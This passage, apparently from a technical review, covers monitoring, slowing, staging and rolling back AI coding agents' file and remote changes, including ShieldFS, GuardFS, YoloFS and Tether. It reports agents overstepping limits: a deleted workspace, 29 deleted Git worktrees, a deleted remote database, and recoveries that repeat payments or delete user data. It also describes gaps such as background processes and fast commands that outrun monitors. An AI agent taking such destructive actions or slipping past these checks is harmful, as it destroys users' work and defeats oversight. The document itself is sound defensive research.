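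The model's share of the time depends heavily on the task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model accounted for 71% to 98% of running time on a set of benchmarks. In the everyday sessions of Zhu and colleagues, it took about 41% of the time the agent spent on a request. Much of the rest went to a few long commands. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took up 85% of the total tool-call time.

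A monitor can use the pause, while the model generates its next request, to check the last call's file operations. The harness holds the next request only if the check has not finished. A five-second check would cause no noticeable delay in more than half of the cases. Five seconds is plenty of time for a program that counts deletions, and may be enough for a second language model to compare the changes with the user's instructions. This would limit many slow mistakes to a single tool call, but it would not stop background processes, such as a development server, which keep running during the pause.

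But one command can do all the damage before the pause begins. `rm -rf` can delete 16,000 empty files in 0.3 seconds. The median tool call is also shorter than the half-second delay in the earlier example, so a typical call would end before an asynchronous monitor could halt it.

*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a report by a Codex user, describes a command that was meant to remove a small temporary folder but apparently deleted the whole workspace. The folder's name was probably lost as the command passed from one shell to another. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, and a check after the call would have found the workspace already empty. A monitor that acted during those 14 seconds could have saved part of it.

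In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working copy of a Git repository. He then approved its suggestion for a clean-up without much thought, and in about 30 seconds it deleted all 29 worktrees and every uncommitted change in them. A check between tool calls could have limited the loss only if the agent removed the worktrees in separate calls.

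Tool calls also make the machine busy just when the monitor has to react. *AgentLens* (2026) describes agents' workloads as sparse over time but dense within tool calls. Two of the harnesses it measured, MetaGPT and SWE-agent, used more than 1.3 seconds of processor time for each second of a tool call, so they kept more than one processor core busy. This load is likely to make a detector outside the kernel react later.

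### Slowing a process instead of killing it

The monitor does not have to choose between letting a suspicious process run and killing it. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, present a modified Linux kernel called pH that makes abnormal programs run more slowly. For each program, pH learns which system calls normally occur close together. It then counts how many of a process's last 128 calls were abnormal. If the count is *a*, each further call has to wait for

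*c* × 2<sup>*a*</sup> seconds,

where *c* is an adjustable factor, set to 0.04 in the tests. One abnormal call leads to waits of 0.08 seconds, four lead to 0.64 seconds, and twelve lead to almost three minutes. An occasional false alarm therefore has little effect, while a process that keeps behaving abnormally comes close to a standstill. In one test, the waits reached at least two hours and effectively stopped an attack.

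For file damage, a wait of *w* seconds per file reduces the rate from *r* to

*r* / (1 + *rw*).

With *w* = 0.08, the clean-up script that deleted 468 files a second would slow to about 12. If the slowdown began at the twentieth file, a half-second delay would lose 6 more files instead of 234. The fast `rm -rf` would slow to about the same rate, and its total loss would fall from 26,820 files to 26. The original speed would hardly matter, because the process would spend nearly all its time waiting. Like a block, the wait has to take effect inside the kernel before each operation, but the monitor can impose it without first establishing that the operation is harmful.

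Somayaji and Forrest used pH on their own computers and found that false alarms could still be disruptive. A clock and a battery monitor were among the first programs it slowed down, because pH quickly formed too narrow a profile of their normal behaviour. When pH delayed the X server, which controls the display, the user's entire session could freeze. Long delays can also exceed a program's time limits, which has much the same effect as killing it.

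If a coding agent switched branches and changed 3,000 files, a delay of 0.08 seconds per file would add four minutes. This is annoying, but killing Git halfway through would leave the project with a mixture of files from both branches. Killing a formatter could be worse if it had just emptied a file and not yet written the new version.

Even more is lost if the monitor also kills the harness. Zheng and colleagues point out in AgentCgroup that the agent then loses the context it has built up, and that a repeated run may take a completely different path. In their measurements, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total task time. Killing only the command's processes avoids most of this loss, because the harness survives and can pass an error message to the model.

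False alarms are common enough for these delays to matter. The earlier example, with one harmful session in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 5%, had about 55 false alarms for each true alarm. If each false alarm slowed the agent for four minutes, users would wait a total of 3.7 hours for every harmful session caught. If a second, more careful check ended each false alarm after ten seconds, the total would fall to about nine minutes. Somayaji and Forrest likewise argue that slowing a process gives the system time for a more sophisticated analysis.

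Zheng and colleagues designed AgentCgroup to slow processes first and then freeze them if necessary. Linux can freeze every process in a cgroup at once and later resume them where they stopped. Frozen processes can't delete more files, so the user can take several minutes to decide whether to resume them. The researchers tested the slowing on memory use, not file operations, using recorded traces from three agent sessions competing for too little memory. All three finished with AgentCgroup, but the kernel killed one without it. A frozen command would still hold its file locks and network connections, and the harness might time out waiting for it.

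## Holding changes back and undoing them

Freezing a process prevents further damage but doesn't restore the files it has already destroyed. If the system can restore them, the user loses much less when an alarm comes late. In the earlier example for the loss formula, where a process destroyed 160 files before it halted, the user would lose some time instead of the files.

### Restoring files after an alarm

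Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues (2016) combined a ransomware detector with automatic recovery in *ShieldFS* because they considered detection alone too late for the first victims of a new attack. Backups don't fully solve this problem because, for performance reasons, they leave the most recent files unprotected, according to a 2017 white paper on the same system, also titled *ShieldFS*.

ShieldFS is a Windows driver that treats every new process as unknown. The first time an unknown process opens a file for writing or deletion, ShieldFS copies the file to a storage area that ordinary programs cannot change. The process continues while ShieldFS's detector examines the process's file activity. If the detector clears the process, ShieldFS schedules the copies for deletion. If the detector classifies the process as malicious, ShieldFS suspends it and restores every file the process changed.

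Continella and colleagues trained the detector on ransomware and on about a month of ordinary activity from 11 volunteers' computers. They then tested ShieldFS on 305 new ransomware samples. The detector recognised 298 (97.7%), and ShieldFS restored all 97,256 affected files. To save time, ShieldFS does not copy a file again if it already has a recent copy. With the age limit for a recent copy set between one and four hours, the estimated overhead was below 1% on the volunteers' recorded workloads.

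Automatic recovery makes false alarms more harmful because it undoes legitimate work. In an offline test, ShieldFS's detector flagged a Visual Studio session that had written 175 files with high entropy. On a live system, ShieldFS could have restored the old versions of those files.

A detector trained on ransomware might judge an agent's `rm -rf` harmless, and the user would then have to notice the loss before ShieldFS deleted its copies of the files. Copying is also slow for large deletions. At 500 MB a second, copying a 700 GB home directory would take 23 minutes and require another 700 GB of free space.

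von der Assen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFS*, instead try to stop harmful changes before they reach the disk. GuardFS is an overlay filesystem for Linux, which means that it receives programs' file operations and passes them on to the real filesystem underneath. A classifier judges each process from its recent reads and writes. The researchers ran eight ransomware samples against about 10 GB of files and compared several responses.

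| Response | Average data lost |
|---|---|
| No defence | 7,425 MB |
| Kill the process once the classifier flags it | 190 MB |
| Ignore a flagged process's changes but report success to it | 66 MB |
| The same, but hold every process's changes for 1 second first | 3.9 MB |
| The same, with a 5-second hold | 0.7 MB |
| Hold changes only until the classifier has judged a new process | 17 MB |

The 5-second hold had the best result, but part of its success probably came from slowing the ransomware down. Each test ended after at most five minutes of encryption. A program that makes one change at a time and waits five seconds for each would make only about 60 changes in that time. At that rate, Git would need more than four hours to replace 3,000 files.

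von der Assen and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work only for the last response in the table. It increased the time to install some server software from 3 to 8 seconds, and the time to archive 977 files from 16 to 20 seconds. They acknowledge that a wrongly flagged program would lose its changes, but they did not measure how much work this would destroy.

### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

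ShieldFS and GuardFS both need a detector to decide which changes to reverse, but file activity alone cannot show whether someone wanted `reports/` deleted. Staging avoids this problem by keeping all of an agent's changes separate from the real files until someone who knows the task has reviewed them.

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of file misuse, built YoloFS, a staging filesystem that runs in the Linux kernel on top of the existing filesystem. The agent's commands read and write files as usual, but their changes go to a separate store. The agent cannot commit these changes to the real files. At the end of the session, the user can commit them, discard them, or leave them staged.

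YoloFS keeps a table in memory that maps each changed path to a staged file, to a real file in another location, or to nothing. To delete a file, it maps the path to nothing and leaves the real file alone. To rename one, it changes the mapping without copying any content. OverlayFS, the standard Linux tool for staging, has to copy the whole file when a program renames it.

Staging also limits the harm a single call can do. If a script empties a database file of several hundred gigabytes, YoloFS creates an empty staged file and leaves the original intact.

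After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it finds a mistake. For example, if an agent creates `notes.md` and then runs `rm -r reports` on a folder that the user wanted to keep, it can return to the snapshot taken before the deletion, which contains both `notes.md` and the folder.

| Step | Files the agent's commands can access | Real files |
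|---|---|---|
| The agent creates `notes.md` | `notes.md`, `reports/` | `reports/` |
| YoloFS takes snapshot 1 | `notes.md`, `reports/` | `reports/` |
| The agent runs `rm -r reports` | `notes.md` | `reports/` |
| YoloFS takes snapshot 2 and lists the deletions | `notes.md` | `reports/` |
| The agent returns to snapshot 1 | `notes.md`, `reports/` | `reports/` |
| The user commits the session | `notes.md`, `reports/` | `notes.md`, `reports/` |

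If the agent had not noticed its mistake, the user could still have discarded the staged changes and kept `reports/`.

YoloFS records every change to the table in a journal, along with the path's previous state, and a snapshot is a marker in that journal. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the journal up to the marker and installs the resulting table. It keeps the abandoned entries so that the user can review what the agent undid, and the agent can redo the change if undoing it was a mistake. If a later command modifies a staged file, YoloFS writes a new version and keeps the old one for the earlier snapshot.

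Because staging cannot reverse a read, YoloFS also controls access. Each path has one of five settings: allow everything, ask about everything, ask only about writes, allow only reading, or deny everything. A folder's setting applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a command tries to open a file that requires permission, the kernel pauses the command and asks the user about that file. The user can save the answer as a rule for later accesses. If the user does not respond in time, YoloFS denies access.

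This lets the user set permissions as the work requires them, without predicting every file the agent will need. The question is also easier to answer than one about a long shell script, because it is about a specific file.

### Whether agents notice unwanted changes

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a code-checking program also deleted source files. The commands ranged from readable scripts to compiled programs without source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the projects and asked the user before proceeding in the other.

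With YoloFS, Claude Code reversed the damage in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In one task, it noticed that a code formatter had deleted two documentation files. It returned to the previous snapshot, read the script and identified the cause.

In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the task. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, an installer replaced settings with defaults, and a repair tool overwrote two settings files. These changes were still staged, so the user could reject them.

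Eight out of 11 is encouraging, but the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. An agent might easily miss two deleted documents among thousands of files from a package installation. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agents running newer models may notice more.

In a second test, 112 routine tasks each required one operation, such as copying or deleting a file. Some involved files outside the project.

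| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Codex did equally well on both measures. A program approved every permission request, so the test does not show whether people make better decisions when the request names a file.

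YoloFS had little effect on speed. Its read and write speeds for a 1 GB staged file were within 2% of those of ext4, the underlying filesystem. In a longer test, the researchers built the Linux kernel, applied a series of patches and rebuilt it after each one. The only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

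However, the 1 GB file was already in the staging area. YoloFS copies an entire real file when a program first opens it for writing, so a small edit to a very large database could cause a long wait.

### Committing changes by policy

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use a fixed policy instead of a person to decide which changes to keep. Their system, developed mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, makes the decision after each command:

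1. Tether starts the command in a temporary copy-on-write layer. The command can read the real files, but any file it changes is copied into the layer first.
2. `strace` records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it.
3. Tether translates the records into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the layer.

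The policy can take earlier commands into account. If an agent copies a sensitive file into `report.txt`, Tether gives the copy the same label and can block a later upload. Like the label-based trackers described earlier, Tether can mislabel a harmless file as sensitive, because it treats anything a program writes as if it may contain anything the program has already read.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. Tether wrongly blocked an action in 5 of 218 harmless sessions (2.3%) from MonitoringBenchHonest and in 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) from LinuxArena. It stopped every harmful session within its scope.

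Of the 74 false positives, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files such as `/etc/passwd`, some of which were side effects of installing a package. Another 17 came from reading secret files, for example when an agent searched the whole disk with `grep -r`. The remaining 7 came from contacting websites not listed in the task description.

These rates may be higher for other kinds of work, because the researchers refined the policy using sessions from the benchmarks. They also set file labels and permitted websites for each task.

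A false alarm in Tether is less disruptive than one in a system that kills the process halfway through. If Tether wrongly rejects a formatter's changes, it discards everything that command did to the files, so no file is left half-written. The agent loses the work of one command and can try again.

The results exclude sessions with background processes or database operations, which Tether cannot yet follow in detail. They also exclude harm that depends on the meaning of a change, such as a bad edit to a file the agent is allowed to modify. Among the remaining sessions that the researchers could replay, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena required judging what a change meant. A stricter policy that bans background processes and database access could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but it would also stop an agent from starting a development server or running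 tests that need a database.

Tether would therefore commit an unwanted deletion of `reports/` if its policy allowed deletions in the project, while YoloFS would keep the deletion staged for the user to review. A combined system could reject clear policy violations and leave the remaining changes for the user to review. For everyday use, Tether would need a faster tracer than `strace`, and Sistla and colleagues suggest eBPF.

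### Secrets and remote effects

Undoing file changes does not undo a leak. Once an agent reads an access key, the harness may send the key to the model's provider as part of the conversation. In the tests of YoloFS, operations inside the project needed no permission, so the agent could have read a key stored there unless the user had added a rule. Tether can hold back a network request, but it cannot recall one it has already forwarded.

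Remote changes also remain after a file rollback. YoloFS could have restored every file on the PocketOS developer's machine, but not the database that the agent had deleted at Railway. If an agent loses track of which remote changes have already happened, it can cause more harm when it tries to recover.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies this problem in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated shopping, mail and payment services. Agents there write blocks of code that make several changes. If a block fails on its third call, the first two changes have already taken effect. The 13,988 recorded runs included 1,897 failed blocks that had requested at least one change before the error. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same calls again.

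Trofimov and Novikov examined a sample of 200 failures and compared the databases before and after each one. In 143 cases, they could confirm a partial change and judge what followed. The agent's recovery caused harm in 30 of these cases. It repeated an earlier change in 20, deleted user data in 4, and made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product, in 6. None of this harm was repaired by the end of the run. After adjusting for the sample's larger share of recent models, they estimated the rate of harmful recovery at 24.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

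Most of the confirmed cases involved the shopping service, and one small model accounted for more than half of them, so the rate may not apply to coding agents. But the same mistake can happen with files. Suppose a script adds the date to the names of 100 files and crashes after 40. If the agent runs it again from the beginning, those 40 files will have the date in their names twice. Restoring the snapshot from before the first attempt, before rerunning the script, would prevent this.

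Remote services often prevent repeated changes by giving each operation an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. In a small trial of 17 cases, this did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated operation a new identifier. Trofimov and Novikov also considered recognising repeats by their content, which would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. However, in 30 cases it would also have matched changes that the task required.

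Changing when the agent records its progress does not solve the problem either. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted 96 tasks involving payments, messages or changes to remote resources, each between the remote action and the record of its completion. When the system acted before recording, recovery failed in 90 tasks. An agent could, for example, repeat a payment because it had no record of the first. When the system recorded before acting, recovery failed in 93, because an agent could skip a payment it had recorded but never made. The remote service has to help, for example by reliably recognising repeated requests.

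### When a rollback restores only part of the state

A rollback can also leave an agent's memory out of sync with its files. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and runs the tests, which pass. If the user then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation, the agent may submit the faulty code because the conversation still shows that the tests passed.

Wu and colleagues looked for such problems in five systems that save and restore agents' work: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. They ran 347 tasks on each system, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and, where necessary, repeated the steps that followed it. The categories in the table can overlap.

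| Problem after the rollback | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out something that the task needed | 67.2% |
| The restored files and other saved state came from different points in the run | 28.2% |
| Outside conditions had changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| A repeated step had a different result that mattered to the task | 67.7% |
| A remote effect remained, but the agent had lost its record of it | 2.3% |

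Mismatched files and records occurred only in Hermes and Cline, in about 70% of runs. Hermes restores project files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files and the task history separately. E2B saves the files and memory of the whole virtual machine together and had neither of the first two problems in the table.

These percentages do not measure how often a rollback harms a user. The researchers chose checkpoints at random after the tasks had finished, while a user would normally choose one for a reason. They also counted any difference that could affect the task's outcome. The rate for remote effects is low partly because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

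YoloFS could have a similar problem because it restores files without restoring running programs or the agent's conversation. The agent needs to remember the mistake to avoid repeating it, but it may also rely on test results from the abandoned version. After a rollback, the harness should tell the agent which files were restored, and the agent should rerun any affected tests.

### Limits of storage and review

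Keeping old versions takes space, and systems that limit this space cannot restore everything. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total, and it leaves out files larger than 10 MB. It might therefore restore a project's source code but not its database.

YoloFS does not copy deleted files, but modified files can take up a lot of space. If an agent changes a 2 GB file in 50 separate commands, the staged versions could occupy 100 GB. Deleted files also continue to take up space until the user commits the deletion, so an agent trying to free space on a full disk may delete many files without making room.

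The final review also works only if the user notices a bad change. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether people do, so the three tasks in which the agent accepted the damage show only that the user had a chance to prevent it. One review at the end interrupts the user less than a prompt for every command, but the list of changes can be far too long to read. The Linux kernel test, for example, ended with more than 100,000 files to commit.

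A shorter list could start with files that existed before the session, have no current copy in Git, and were deleted or lost most of their contents. In the deployment task, a deleted `src/` folder would then be near the top, unless the user had already committed it.
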